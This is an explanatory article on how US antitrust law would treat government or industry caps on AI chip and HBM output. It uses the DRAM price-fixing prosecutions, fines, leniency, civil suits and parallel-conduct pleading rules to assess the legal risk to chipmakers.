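# Antitrust liability for coordinated limits on chip output: the DRAM cases and what a government cap on AI chips would need

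## What an AI chip cap is, and why competition law reaches it

An AI chip output cap limits how many AI accelerators, or how much of a component they need, manufacturers may produce in a given period. AI accelerators are specialised processors used to train and run AI models. Memory is the most important component here. Computers, phones and servers use dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) as their working memory, and AI accelerators use a stacked form of it called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Training the largest AI models takes many thousands of accelerators, so a government that controlled the supply of chips would have some control over how fast AI advances. Several groups worried about dangerous AI have proposed such limits.

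A cap on AI chips is in tension with competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, which forbids competitors to agree to produce less because scarcity raises prices. In the 2000s several memory manufacturers, including Samsung and the company now called SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices. A chipmaker that cut its output because a government wanted fewer AI chips would need to know whether the government's wish or order was a defence. That depends largely on who sets the limit on total output and who divides it up.

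### The published proposals

Even proposals for strict international control of AI rarely include caps on chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements and found production caps in only two. Most of the eight would track new chips or monitor how their owners use them, without limiting how many are made.

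One of the two is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop large-scale AI training. An Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, would govern the treaty, and under Article VI it "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits are meant to allow the replacement of old chips and modest growth in approved uses, while preventing any country from stockpiling enough chips to race towards superintelligence after leaving the treaty. The article would also halt production at any plant that inspectors cannot monitor. Monitoring would run from the fabrication of HBM and logic chips (the processors themselves)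 through testing, packaging and assembly. Scher and colleagues also considered banning new AI chips, but preferred to let production continue because monitored chips would still do useful work. They published a shorter version in 2026, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI.

The important gap for a chipmaker is that this draft contains a power to limit total chip output but no rule for dividing that total among producers.

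The other proposal is more specific. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would have countries or blocs such as the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan allocate production quotas to their own manufacturers. An international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance" would coordinate them. A quota is one producer's permitted share of the capped total. Chipmakers would need a licence to manufacture above a set threshold and would log every batch of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, in a tamper-proof ledger. A company that exceeded its quota or falsified its figures could be fined, lose its licence, or lose access to the lithography machines and design software it needs. Governments could raise or lower the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed.

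Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on three models that have little in common legally. The US Drug Enforcement Administration, a regulator, orders companies to keep within annual production quotas for controlled substances, which it sets according to projected legitimate need. OPEC, a group of sovereign oil-exporting states, coordinates its members' output. In the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, Congress created a programme that used subsidies and penalties to make farmers grow less.

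*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspections to confirm that a chip factory, or fab, does not exceed a maximum number of chips. It also lists shutting down particular fabs entirely, which outsiders could confirm from satellite images and electricity use.

Neither proposal is near adoption. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. In September 2026 the AI industry proposed a milder measure, slowing the development of the most advanced models. President Trump rejected it, saying that America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. Little of the legal groundwork has been done either. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance,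 compare only technical feasibility and expressly set legal obstacles aside.

### Who makes AI chips

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia leads by a wide margin, AMD competes with it, and Broadcom designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators such as Google, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Most of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan, where Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the processor to its memory. South Korea's Samsung runs a rival manufacturing business, and some federally subsidised plants in the United States have begun production. All the advanced fabs depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies supply the high-bandwidth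 memory (HBM). Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) put South Korea's SK Hynix at 50 per cent of that market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33 and the American company Micron at 18 (rounded figures). Nvidia buys the most HBM and Google's demand is growing fastest, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026). China has a smaller supply chain of its own. Its memory maker CXMT held 10 per cent of the overall DRAM market in the same quarter, up from 4 per cent a year before, though Counterpoint Research lists no HBM share for it.

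Koopmanschap and Barten count this concentration as an advantage because there are so few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers that inspectors could watch them all, and in the worst case governments could halt production entirely. An antitrust lawyer would see the same concentration as good conditions for a cartel, because three producers can reach an understanding, and notice when one breaks it, far more easily than thirty can.

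### Why limiting output amounts to fixing the price

Suppose demand for a memory chip is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold, and each unit costs 20 to make. If producers compete until the price falls to cost, they sell 80 units at 20 each.

Now the producers agree to make only 60 units. Buyers want exactly 60 units at a price of 100 − 60, or 40, so the price doubles even though the producers never discussed it. Producers earn 20 above cost on each of the 60 units, a gain of 1,200, which buyers pay through the higher price. Buyers also go without 20 units that they would have bought at the old price. Those units were worth between 20 and 40 to them, on average 10 more than they cost, so buyers lose a further 200. Their total loss is 1,400.

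If the producers had agreed on a price of 40 and left output alone, buyers would have bought 60 units and every figure would have been the same. This is why American courts treat the two agreements alike. In *General Leaseways, Inc. v. National Truck Leasing Association*, Judge Posner (1984) reasoned the same way and concluded that "raising price, reducing output, and dividing markets have the same anticompetitive effects". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, tells businesses that an agreement to restrict output is "just as illegal as direct price fixing". It adds that showing prices were reasonable is no defense.

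If a government imposed the limit of 60 for safety, buyers would still lose 1,400, and producers would still gain 1,200 unless the government charged for the quotas or taxed the profit away. A cap can therefore be very profitable for the companies under it at the public's expense, which is a reason to scrutinize any producer that volunteers for one.

In this example, three equal producers that never spoke to each other would each make 20 units if each chose its most profitable output on the assumption that the other two would not change theirs. Total output would again be 60 units and the price 40. Economists call this Cournot competition. A high price in a market with three sellers is therefore not proof of an agreement, which is what the American statute forbids.

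### The American rules in outline

That statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 (*15 USC 1*) outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade "among the several States, or with foreign nations". The Supreme Court decided long ago that this covers only unreasonable restraints, as the FTC explains in its guide to the antitrust laws. Read literally, the section would forbid even two shopkeepers from forming a partnership.

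Courts have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, are unlawful without proof of their effects, and the defendants may not argue that the agreements did good. Posner (2012), in *In re Sulfuric Acid Antitrust Litigation*, described the rule as meant for practices that experience has shown to have "no (or trivial) redeeming benefits ever". Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its competitive benefits. The plaintiff must usually show that the defendants have market power, meaning that they can raise prices without losing so many sales that the price soon falls back.

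The sulfuric acid case involved a cut in production that escaped the per se rule. Canadian environmental law required two mining companies to capture the sulphur dioxide from their smelters, which left them with large amounts of unwanted sulfuric acid. To sell the acid in the United States, they signed contracts with American acid producers, who agreed to curtail their own production and distribute the Canadian acid instead. Buyers sued, arguing that this was a plain agreement to restrict output. The court disagreed because the contracts might well have helped a cheap new supplier enter the American market, and so lowered the price in the end, and because judges had never seen a case quite like it. Chipmakers that jointly capped their output could not use the same argument, since the purpose of a cap is to reduce the number of chips.

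A violation of Section 1 can be a crime. The statute sets maximum penalties of a $100 million fine for a corporation, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. The Department of Justice brings the criminal cases and in practice reserves them for clear-cut cartels. In civil cases, the government can ask a court to stop the conduct, and private parties can sue for treble damages, which are three times the loss they prove. In the example above, buyers who paid an extra 20 on each of 60 units could claim 3,600 from producers that had gained 1,200.

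Federal law generally allows only direct purchasers to recover damages, but many states let indirect purchasers sue under state law. A direct purchaser buys from a member of the cartel, as Nvidia does when it buys HBM from SK Hynix. An indirect purchaser buys from a reseller or device maker, like a cloud company that buys finished accelerators from Nvidia.

In American antitrust law, "state action" means action by one of the fifty states, not by the federal government. State-action immunity, a doctrine that shields some restraints imposed by those states, therefore does not protect a chipmaker that follows an order from the President or the Department of Commerce. Any protection for that chipmaker has to come from federal law.

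### Four ways to design a cap

A government that wanted fewer AI chips could go about it in at least four ways.

| Design | Who sets the total | Who sets each producer's quota | What binds the producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The producers, at a government's urging | The producers | Only their own agreement |
| B | A government | The producers | A government total and their own agreement on shares |
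| C | A government | The same government | A binding rule for each producer |
| D | A treaty, as national totals | Each state, for its own producers | Quotas that each state issues under the treaty |

Take the market of 60 units again, and suppose the three HBM makers supply all of it. Under design A, officials ask the companies for restraint, and the companies agree among themselves to make 60 in total. Under design B, a government sets the limit of 60 by law and leaves the companies to meet and divide it. Under design C, the government orders each company to make no more than 20, so they have nothing to negotiate. Under design D, a treaty might allot 45 units to South Korea and 15 to the United States. South Korea would then issue quotas to SK Hynix and Samsung, and the United States would issue one to Micron.

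Designs A and B require competitors to agree with each other on output, which Section 1 forbids. Designs C and D require no such agreement, although the companies might still lobby over the figures or exchange information about them.

Not all of the published proposals fit neatly into the table. Scher and colleagues specify only a total, so their treaty could lead to B, C or D, depending on how its members shared out the chips. The drug quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite are an example of C, while their own plan, in which states allocate quotas under an international agreement, is closest to D. Their alternative, the Chip Producers Alliance, would also be a version of D if its members were governments, as OPEC's are. If its members were chipmakers, it would be B or even A, and competitors would be meeting to discuss how much each of them should produce.

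## The DRAM price-fixing prosecutions and their penalties

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three companies that now make high-bandwidth memory, belonged to a cartel in ordinary DRAM between about 1999 and 2002. Samsung and Hynix (SK Hynix's name at the time) pleaded guilty in the United States, as did Infineon of Germany and Elpida of Japan. Micron cooperated with prosecutors and escaped prosecution. The cases are a good guide to the penalties memory makers would risk if they agreed to produce less, but less so to how a court would treat such an agreement, because the criminal charges concerned prices. The claim that the companies also coordinated production cuts comes from civil suits.

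### How the case began, and what Micron gained

On 17 June 2002, Micron received a subpoena from a federal grand jury in northern California. CRN's *Micron* and The Register's *DoJ gets up Micron's nose* (2002) both covered the company's statement confirming it. Prosecutors were investigating the whole industry, and Micron promised to cooperate but did not believe it had broken the antitrust laws. Prosecutors later charged a conspiracy that they said had ended on about 15 June, two days before the subpoena arrived.

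The first person prosecutors charged was Alfred Censullo, a regional sales manager at Micron. He took part in telephone conferences at which Micron's managers recommended prices for the biggest computer makers. According to the plea papers (Department of Justice, 2004), the managers also discussed what rival suppliers would charge the same customers in the next round of negotiations, and Censullo sometimes wrote the rivals' prices in a notebook. After the subpoena, he withheld some documents and altered others. The Department of Justice alleged that he made the alterations to disguise the source and accuracy of the information. The source matters because a seller can learn a rival's price lawfully, for instance from a customer bargaining for a better one. Censullo pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice in January 2004 and received six months of home detention.

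Micron entered the Justice Department's Corporate Leniency Policy, which spares one member of a cartel, normally the first to come forward. In return for its complete cooperation, Micron faced no prosecution, fines or other penalties, according to InternetNews' *Samsung Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing*. In PowerPulse's *Micron Technology Reports It Will Not Be Penalized*, Micron's chief executive, Steve Appleton, confirmed that the company had been giving evidence, but argued that producers could not control prices unless they controlled the entire market. By November 2004, Appleton had admitted that the investigation had revealed evidence of price fixing by Micron employees, according to the City of Los Angeles' *First Amended Complaint for Damages*, filed in one of the later civil suits.

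The Department of Justice's *Three Samsung Executives Agree To Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006) lists Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida as the four companies that prosecutors charged with price fixing. Some accounts mistakenly include Micron among the companies that pleaded guilty.

Leniency programmes work by giving every member of a cartel a reason to distrust the others. If the three HBM makers secretly agreed to limit output, each would know that either of the other two could report the agreement in exchange for leniency and leave the remaining companies to face charges. The threat would be weaker if the companies announced the pause openly, since none of them would have a secret to report, but announcing the agreement would not make it any more lawful.

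### What the four companies admitted

The Department of Justice's *Information* (2005), the formal charge against Samsung, describes the scheme in four steps, and the charge against Elpida uses nearly the same words. Employees of rival producers met, telephoned and wrote to each other about the prices of DRAM for particular computer makers. They agreed to charge those customers certain prices. The companies then quoted prices that matched the agreement. They also exchanged information on their sales to the same customers, so that each could check whether the others were keeping to it.

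The fourth step, exchanging sales figures, helped the suppliers detect cheating, which is a problem for every cartel. If four suppliers all quote $5 for a chip that costs much less to make, any one of them can win the whole order by secretly offering $4.90. Without the others' sales figures, a supplier that lost an order could not tell whether a rival had cheated or the customer had bought less.

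An AI chip cap would also require output data, since somebody has to check that no producer has exceeded its quota. If producers sent this data to each other, the exchange would closely resemble this part of the DRAM scheme. They could avoid this by sending the data to a government inspector who kept each company's figures from the others.

The customers were Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Apple, IBM and Gateway. They bought memory in bulk under contracts and renegotiated prices often. Infineon renegotiated its prices with them every two weeks, according to the City of Los Angeles complaint. The plaintiffs in that suit alleged that contacts among the suppliers intensified in the days before each round of bids. They also alleged that at least 48 people at Samsung, and at least 19 each at Micron, Hynix and Elpida, communicated with competitors about prices.

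The companies admitted only mixed success in controlling prices. DRAM prices fell steeply at times between 1999 and 2002. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2004), Infineon accepted that it and its rivals had agreed to slow the decline, "with varying levels of effectiveness", and that in other periods they had agreed on increases and succeeded in charging them to certain customers. Hynix accepted the same account in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2005) the following spring. These admissions are hard to reconcile with Appleton's argument that nobody can control prices without controlling the whole market. Under the per se rule, the agreements that failed to hold prices up were as unlawful as the ones that worked. An agreement among chipmakers to cut output would likewise be unlawful even if they missed their target.

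The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2005) with Samsung goes further, including among the agreed facts that Samsung "substantially added DRAM capacity and expanded output" while the cartel was running. Chipmakers get more memory out of each wafer as they shrink their circuits, and in a growing market a company can sell more every year while still agreeing with its rivals on what to charge customers such as Dell. Samsung's guilty plea therefore cannot be read as a confession that it restricted production.

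### The allegations about production

Prosecutors charged none of the four companies with agreeing to limit output, but buyers did make that accusation. The City of Los Angeles and nearly a hundred other Californian cities, counties, school districts and public agencies sued Micron, Hynix, Infineon, Elpida and three other producers in state court under California's antitrust law. They had bought memory chips, and computers and printers containing them, and claimed that the cartel had raised the prices of both the chips and the machines.

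In the spring of 1998, a vice president of Hyundai Electronics America, a predecessor of Hynix, allegedly wrote an article addressed to the whole industry, which was oversupplied. The vice president proposed that all DRAM makers shut down production for a limited time to stabilise prices, asked them to "play fairly", and warned that a single "rogue player" could spoil the plan.

The City of Los Angeles and its fellow plaintiffs alleged that the producers jointly cut supply in 2001. At a meeting of manufacturers that autumn, an executive of the Taiwanese company Mosel Vitelic allegedly reported that they had reached a "basis for understanding" and would "trim some production starting in September". The plaintiffs also accused the producers of running down stocks in the supply hubs, warehouses beside the computer makers' factories, to make memory look scarcer than it was. Micron's head of sales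 had allegedly discussed the "problem" of oversupply with the chief executives of Samsung and Infineon. Contract prices dropped below $1 in December 2001, then climbed towards $4 or $5.

These allegations vary in strength. The 1998 article was a public invitation, which becomes an agreement only if competitors take it up. The 2001 remark is much more damaging because it refers to an existing understanding, though one executive's words do not show how much production the companies went on to cut, if any. The price rise is consistent with an output agreement, but also with the price agreements that the companies admitted. The plaintiffs further alleged that the producers had lied to customers by blaming higher prices on shortages and restricted output. Both accusations can be true, since companies could cut output a little and exaggerate the cut, but the second makes the producers' talk of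 scarcity weaker evidence that scarcity was real.

No criminal court will decide whether the companies also agreed to limit output, because when Infineon, Hynix and Samsung pleaded guilty, prosecutors promised not to charge them over any other part of a conspiracy involving the "production or sale of DRAM", a phrase wide enough to cover such an agreement. California's municipalities and public bodies settled their civil claims in 2010. Later DRAM suits have dealt with production cuts more directly, and the central question in them is how a plaintiff can prove that companies agreed on cuts that each might have made alone.

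If a plaintiff could prove an agreement, whether it fixed prices or limited output would matter little for liability, since American courts condemn both. The penalties would come from the same statutes.

### Fines, prison terms and a failed trial

The companies agreed to plead guilty one by one. Infineon was the first, announcing its deal in September 2004. Its plea agreement included a promise to help with the investigation, which put pressure on the rest. The table follows the tally in the Department of Justice's *Elpida Memory Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2006).

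| Company | Guilty plea | Fine | Prison terms for executives, to November 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon | October 2004 | $160 million | Four executives, 4 to 6 months |
| Hynix | May 2005 | $185 million | Four executives, 5 to 8 months |
| Samsung | November 2005 | $300 million | Four executives, 7 to 8 months |
| Elpida | Agreed in January 2006 | $84 million | One executive, 7 months |

The corporate fines came to $729 million, and fines on individuals brought the total above $731 million. Samsung's fine was then the second-largest criminal antitrust fine in American history, according to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005).

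Each of the thirteen executives in the table also paid or agreed to pay $250,000. The maximum penalty at the time was three years in prison and a $350,000 fine, as InternetNews' *Infineon Execs Plead Guilty to Price Fixing* reported. Congress raised those limits to ten years and $1 million for offences from 22 June 2004 onwards. Most of the thirteen lived abroad or were foreign citizens. The three Korean executives who settled in March 2006 agreed not to contest American jurisdiction, so the government did not need to extradite them.

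The fines on Hynix and Elpida were less of a burden than their totals suggest. Hynix was in financial trouble, and prosecutors accepted that a larger fine would threaten its survival. They let it pay $10 million at first and the rest over five years without interest, whereas Samsung paid interest on its instalments. Elpida began as a joint venture of the Japanese companies NEC and Hitachi, whose own sales made up about three-quarters of the sales it was held responsible for. Elpida funded only $9.5 million of its $84 million fine itself, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Elpida reaches settlement on antitrust investigation*. NEC and Hitachi promised to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge them.

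Elpida pleaded guilty to a second crime, which resembles sharing out a production cap more than anything else in the DRAM cases. In March 2002 Sun Microsystems, a server maker, invited suppliers to bid for its memory orders. According to the Department of Justice's *Japanese Company Agrees To Plead Guilty To Participating In Dram Price-Fixing Conspiracy* (2006), Elpida and a competitor divided the business between themselves and, for one lot of memory, submitted "complementary" bids, which the losing company intended to lose so that the agreed winner would face no real competition. Elpida's vice president of sales, James Sogas, admitted to coordinating bids in an earlier Sun auction as well, in December 2001.

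Under design B, a government would fix total output and leave Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix to decide how to divide it. Elpida and its competitor similarly divided Sun's order, but no government had limited how much memory Sun could buy. Whether a government limit on the total would excuse an agreement about the shares depends on the law that created the limit and cannot be determined from the Elpida case.

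The government tried only one DRAM price-fixing case before a jury, and it did not win a conviction. In October 2006 a grand jury indicted Gary Swanson, who had been senior vice president for memory sales at Hynix's American subsidiary, together with two Samsung executives, Il Ung Kim and Young Bae Rha. Kim agreed in 2007 to plead guilty and go to prison, while the charges against Rha were still pending when Swanson's trial ended. May (2008), in *Mistrial Declared in DRAM Price Fixing Suit Against Executive*, reported that Swanson's jurors twice told the judge they could not agree on a verdict. The judge declared a mistrial on 6 March 2008. Ernst (2008), in *No 2nd Trial For Exec In DRAM Price-Fixing Suit*, noted that prosecutors dropped the case later that month and that the trial had lasted eleven days.

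Although a hung jury proves neither guilt nor innocence, it does suggest that contacts which lead a company to plead guilty may not convince a jury that a particular manager joined a conspiracy. A guilty plea sets no precedent, because the judge accepts facts that both sides have agreed on and has no dispute to resolve. The DRAM prosecutions therefore established that these companies fixed prices and punished them for it, but produced almost no new law on what counts as an agreement.

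### The European decision and the civil suits

The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, did not finish its own case until May 2010. Its findings closely match the American ones, and the offence again concerned prices. The Commission's *Antitrust* (2010) describes a network of mostly two-way contacts through which ten producers shared secret information and coordinated the prices they quoted to major makers of computers and servers in Europe. The Commission dated the cartel from July 1998, nine months earlier than American prosecutors did.

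The fines came to €331 million. Samsung owed the most, at €145.7 million, followed by Infineon at €56.7 million and Hynix at €51.5 million. Micron owed nothing because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission in 2002. Infineon, Hynix and Samsung came forward later and received smaller reductions for helping: 45 per cent for Infineon, 27 per cent for Hynix and 18 per cent for Samsung. Every company that paid a fine got a further 10 per cent off for settling. Toshiba, Mitsubishi and the Taiwanese producer Nanya, which American prosecutors never charged, also had to pay.

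Each authority punishes the harm to its own market, so a company can be fined in several places for the same cartel. Micron had promises of leniency from both US and European authorities. For an AI chip agreement, a US promise of leniency would be much less useful without matching promises from the European Commission and authorities elsewhere.

Leniency did not protect Micron from lawsuits by its customers. American prosecutors did not seek restitution, which would have made offenders repay their victims, because computer makers and other buyers had already filed suits that could win them several times their losses. Samsung's $300 million fine went into a government fund for victims of crime in general, according to eWeek's *Samsung to Pay Up in Chip Price-Fixing Case*, so buyers who wanted compensation had to sue for it.

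The attorneys general of more than thirty states also sued, on behalf of both direct and indirect purchasers. NAAG, their national association, records two main settlements. In 2007, Samsung and Winbond, a smaller Taiwanese producer, agreed to pay $113 million. In 2010, Micron and five other manufacturers agreed to pay $173 million over two years, with interest, and to train their employees in antitrust law. Micron had paid no fine in the United States or Europe, but its share of the 2010 settlement was $66.8 million, well over a third of the total, according to Good Jobs First, an organisation that tracks corporate penalties.

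The largest civil claim failed. Rambus, which designs memory technology and licenses it to manufacturers, accused Micron and Hynix of conspiring to keep its RDRAM design out of the market in favour of the type of DRAM that became standard. Rambus sought nearly $4 billion, according to Compass Lexecon (2011), whose economists testified for the defence. California law would have tripled any award, to about $12 billion by Digital Trends' calculation. Micron argued that RDRAM had failed because it cost more to make, had design problems, and came from a company that manufacturers found hard to do business with. The jury sided with Micron and Hynix in November 2011.

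Rambus sued as a designer of memory rather than a buyer, which makes its suit relevant to an output cap. Chipmakers that agreed to stop making certain products could face claims from the designers of those products as well as from customers who could no longer buy them.

### How Samsung's fine was worked out

American judges must consult the Sentencing Guidelines, which are advisory, to calculate a range of fines. For a cartel, the base fine is 20 per cent of the sales that the agreement affected, so the court doesn't have to estimate what the cartel actually gained. The court then multiplies the base fine by numbers that depend on how blameworthy the company was. Samsung and the prosecutors set out each step in the Department of Justice's *Joint Sentencing Memorandum* (2005), and Elpida's calculation appears in the Department of Justice's *Joint Sentencing Memorandum* (2006). The last column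 of the table applies Samsung's score to a hypothetical chipmaker with $100 billion of affected AI chip sales.

| Step | Samsung | Elpida | Imaginary AI chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected sales in the United States | $1.2 billion | $425 million | $100 billion |
| Base fine (20 per cent) | $240 million | $85 million | $20 billion |
| Culpability score | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Multipliers for that score | 1.6 to 3.2 | 1.2 to 2.4 | 1.6 to 3.2 |
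| Range of fines | $384–768 million | $102–204 million | $32–64 billion |
| Actual fine | $300 million | $84 million | – |

Every company begins with a culpability score of 5. Samsung gained 5 more points because it had more than 5,000 staff and people in the company took part in or tolerated the crime. Elpida, a smaller company, gained 3 on the same grounds. Both lost 2 points for cooperating and accepting responsibility. An effective antitrust compliance programme could have reduced their scores further, but neither company got credit for one.

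The prosecutors then asked the court to set a fine below the range in return for Samsung's further help. Samsung had agreed to hand over documents held outside the United States, which a grand jury subpoena could not reach, and to make its executives available for interviews. Its fine was 22 per cent below the bottom of the range. If the imaginary chipmaker received the same discount, it would still owe $25 billion.

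Affected sales could plausibly reach $100 billion, for two reasons. First, they accumulate over the life of the agreement, which for DRAM lasted about three years. A chipmaker with $25 billion of affected sales a year would reach $100 billion in four years. Second, Samsung's total in the DRAM case counted only certain products sold in the United States to the six computer makers. A cut in output raises the price for all buyers, so prosecutors could count sales to every American buyer. It is less clear whether they could also count chips delivered to American companies abroad, a question that caused difficulty for foreign buyers of DRAM.

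### Statutory limits, treble damages and joint liability

The guidelines cannot raise a fine above the statutory maximum. The Sherman Act's maximum was $10 million for Samsung and is $100 million today, both too low for a fine of $300 million, let alone $32 billion. Prosecutors get past the Sherman Act limit by using a general sentencing statute, *18 USC 3571(d)*, which permits a fine of up to twice the conspirators' gain or twice their victims' loss, whichever is greater.

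To justify a $300 million fine, prosecutors had to be ready to show that the cartel as a whole had gained, or cost its victims, at least $150 million. An average overcharge of only about 6 per cent on the roughly $2.5 billion of affected sales by Samsung, Hynix and Elpida would have been enough, even without counting Infineon's sales. Nobody proved the overcharge, because each company gave up its right to contest the calculation when it pleaded guilty. Infineon also gave up any right to have a jury decide, beyond reasonable doubt, the facts that set its maximum fine.

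A chipmaker that went to trial could insist that prosecutors prove the gain from the conspiracy. Suppose the imaginary chipmaker's fellow conspirators had another $100 billion of affected sales among them. For a fine of $32 billion, prosecutors would have to prove that the group gained $16 billion, or 8 per cent of the $200 billion that buyers paid. They would need a convincing estimate of what AI chips would have cost without the agreement, which is difficult when demand and technology change so quickly. But a severe cap could make the gain easy to prove. In the earlier example, producers cut output from 80 units to 60 and the price doubled. If that happened to AI chips, half of the $200 billion would be overcharge, and the law would permit a fine far above the guideline range.

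In practice, a court is unlikely to bankrupt one of the three companies that supply the world's HBM. It could avoid doing so by reducing the penalty, as happened with Hynix because of its weak finances, but that reduction is for companies that cannot pay. The HBM makers would probably be too profitable to qualify, particularly if the cap itself had raised their prices.

Damages come on top of the fine. If direct purchasers such as Nvidia proved the same overcharge of $16 billion, federal law would triple it to $48 billion. Indirect purchasers could bring separate claims under state laws, so the producers might pay more than once for a single overcharge. That risk is limited, since the court in the DRAM litigation dismissed some of the indirect purchasers' state-law claims.

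Each member of a cartel is also liable for all the damages, including those from its rivals' sales, under a rule called joint and several liability. The imaginary chipmaker made only half of the affected sales, but the buyers could collect the full $48 billion from it. If its fellow conspirators settled early for $10 billion, the court would subtract their payment after tripling the damages, leaving the chipmaker owing $38 billion. Federal antitrust law gives it no right to recover any of that from the others. Because the cost of losing grows each time a co-defendant settles cheaply, even a defendant with a respectable chance of winning at trial may prefer to settle.

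Congress softened this rule in 2004 for companies that win leniency. If such a company also gives the plaintiffs satisfactory help with their case, it owes only single damages, and only on its own sales. The imaginary chipmaker, whose half of the sales included $8 billion of overcharge, would pay no fine and owe $8 billion in damages instead of up to $48 billion. The other cartel members would remain liable for the rest. Any company that had joined an unlawful limit on chip output would therefore have a strong financial reason to be the first to report it.

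## When parallel production cuts count as an agreement

Samsung, Hynix and the others admitted that they had agreed on prices, so no court had to decide whether an agreement existed. If no company confesses, buyers have to argue from what they can see, which may be only that several producers cut output at about the same time. Buyers have twice sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron on that basis. Federal courts dismissed the first round of suits, which concerned supply between 2016 and 2018. In November 2026 a judge allowed a second case to proceed over cuts that began in late 2022 and continued through the AI boom. Buyers have not proved their allegations in either round.

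Producers under an AI chip cap would also limit output at the same time, and a court might have to decide whether they were obeying a government or colluding.

### How producers can cut together without agreeing

In the imaginary market used earlier, demand is P = 100 − Q, each unit costs 20, and three producers acting alone make 20 units each. The price is 40 and each producer earns 400. Suppose one producer cuts its output to 15 and waits to see whether the others follow. If the other two stay at 20, the price rises to 45, the first producer's profit falls to 375, and the others earn 500 each. If the others also cut to 15, the three sell 45 units at a price of 55 and each earns 525.

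The producer that moves first therefore risks 25 for the chance of gaining 125. It does not have to speak to its rivals, because they can read about the cut in its quarterly results. Each rival will be tempted to go back to 20 while the other two stay at 15, which would earn it 600. But the other two would notice and do the same, and everyone would return to earning 400. Companies that expect to compete for years may each decide separately to stay at 15 and keep earning 525.

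Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is lawful. Petrol stations on opposite corners do much the same when they match each other's prices. Judge Jeffrey White, who dismissed the suit over 2016–2018, wrote in *In re: Dynamic Random Access Memory (DRAM) Indirect Purchaser Litigation* (FindLaw, 2020) that parallel restraint can cost buyers as much as a cartel would, but that the law permits it "because there is no remedy". A court can order companies to stop meeting, but it can hardly order them to ignore what their rivals are doing, and it would have to set prices itself to undo the harm.

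There is a respectable argument the other way. In 2002 another federal appeals court observed that a company that raises its price hoping others will follow could be making an offer, which its rivals accept by raising theirs. On that view, the producers in the example have made a contract without speaking to each other. White acknowledged the argument, but courts generally require companies to have reached an understanding before they acted.

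### What a complaint has to contain

A defendant in an American civil case can ask the judge to dismiss the complaint before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The Supreme Court set the standard for claims about agreements between competitors in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007).

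William Twombly and Lawrence Marcus sued the regional telephone companies that had inherited AT&T's local monopolies. Congress had opened those monopolies to competition in 1996. The companies all allegedly obstructed new competitors, and none seriously tried to compete in a neighbour's territory. The head of one company had reportedly said that doing so might earn "a quick dollar" but would not be right. The plaintiffs inferred that the companies had agreed not to compete with each other.

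The Court held that this was not enough. Each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, whatever the others did. The Court also saw an "obvious alternative explanation" for why the companies stayed out of each other's territory. The government had sanctioned these monopolies for decades, and each company was used to them and expected its neighbours to stay in their own territories.

After *Twombly*, a complaint needs "enough factual matter (taken as true) to suggest that an agreement was made", but the plaintiffs do not have to show that an agreement is probable. Parallel conduct is equally consistent with independent decisions, so they must also allege "plus factors", which are facts that point towards an agreement. In one example that the Court mentioned and both sides had accepted, several competitors make complex and unprecedented changes in pricing at the very same time, for no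 other discernible reason.

The Court was strict at this early stage because discovery is expensive. It cited a report that discovery can make up 90 per cent of a lawsuit's cost when the parties use it heavily, and it feared that defendants would settle weak cases to avoid that expense. But the best evidence of a secret agreement is usually in the defendants' own files, which plaintiffs cannot search until they have made a plausible case.

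If the plaintiffs survive a motion to dismiss, the defendants can still ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, after discovery. To defeat that request, the plaintiffs need evidence that tends to rule out independent action.

### The suit over 2016–2018

The plaintiffs in the first DRAM supply case accused Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of having "conspired in plain sight". The three companies together held 96 per cent of the world market, and the plaintiffs had bought phones, computers and tablets containing the companies' memory.

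According to their complaint, Samsung had been expanding to win market share, and the price of a DRAM chip fell from $2.50 in 2014 to $1 in 2016. In late 2015 Samsung began stockpiling chips to reduce supply, but its rivals did not join. It tried again in the third quarter of 2016, and this time SK Hynix and Micron followed a quarter later. Prices rose 350 per cent and all three companies set revenue records. Prices began to fall in early 2018, shortly after Chinese regulators opened an inquiry.

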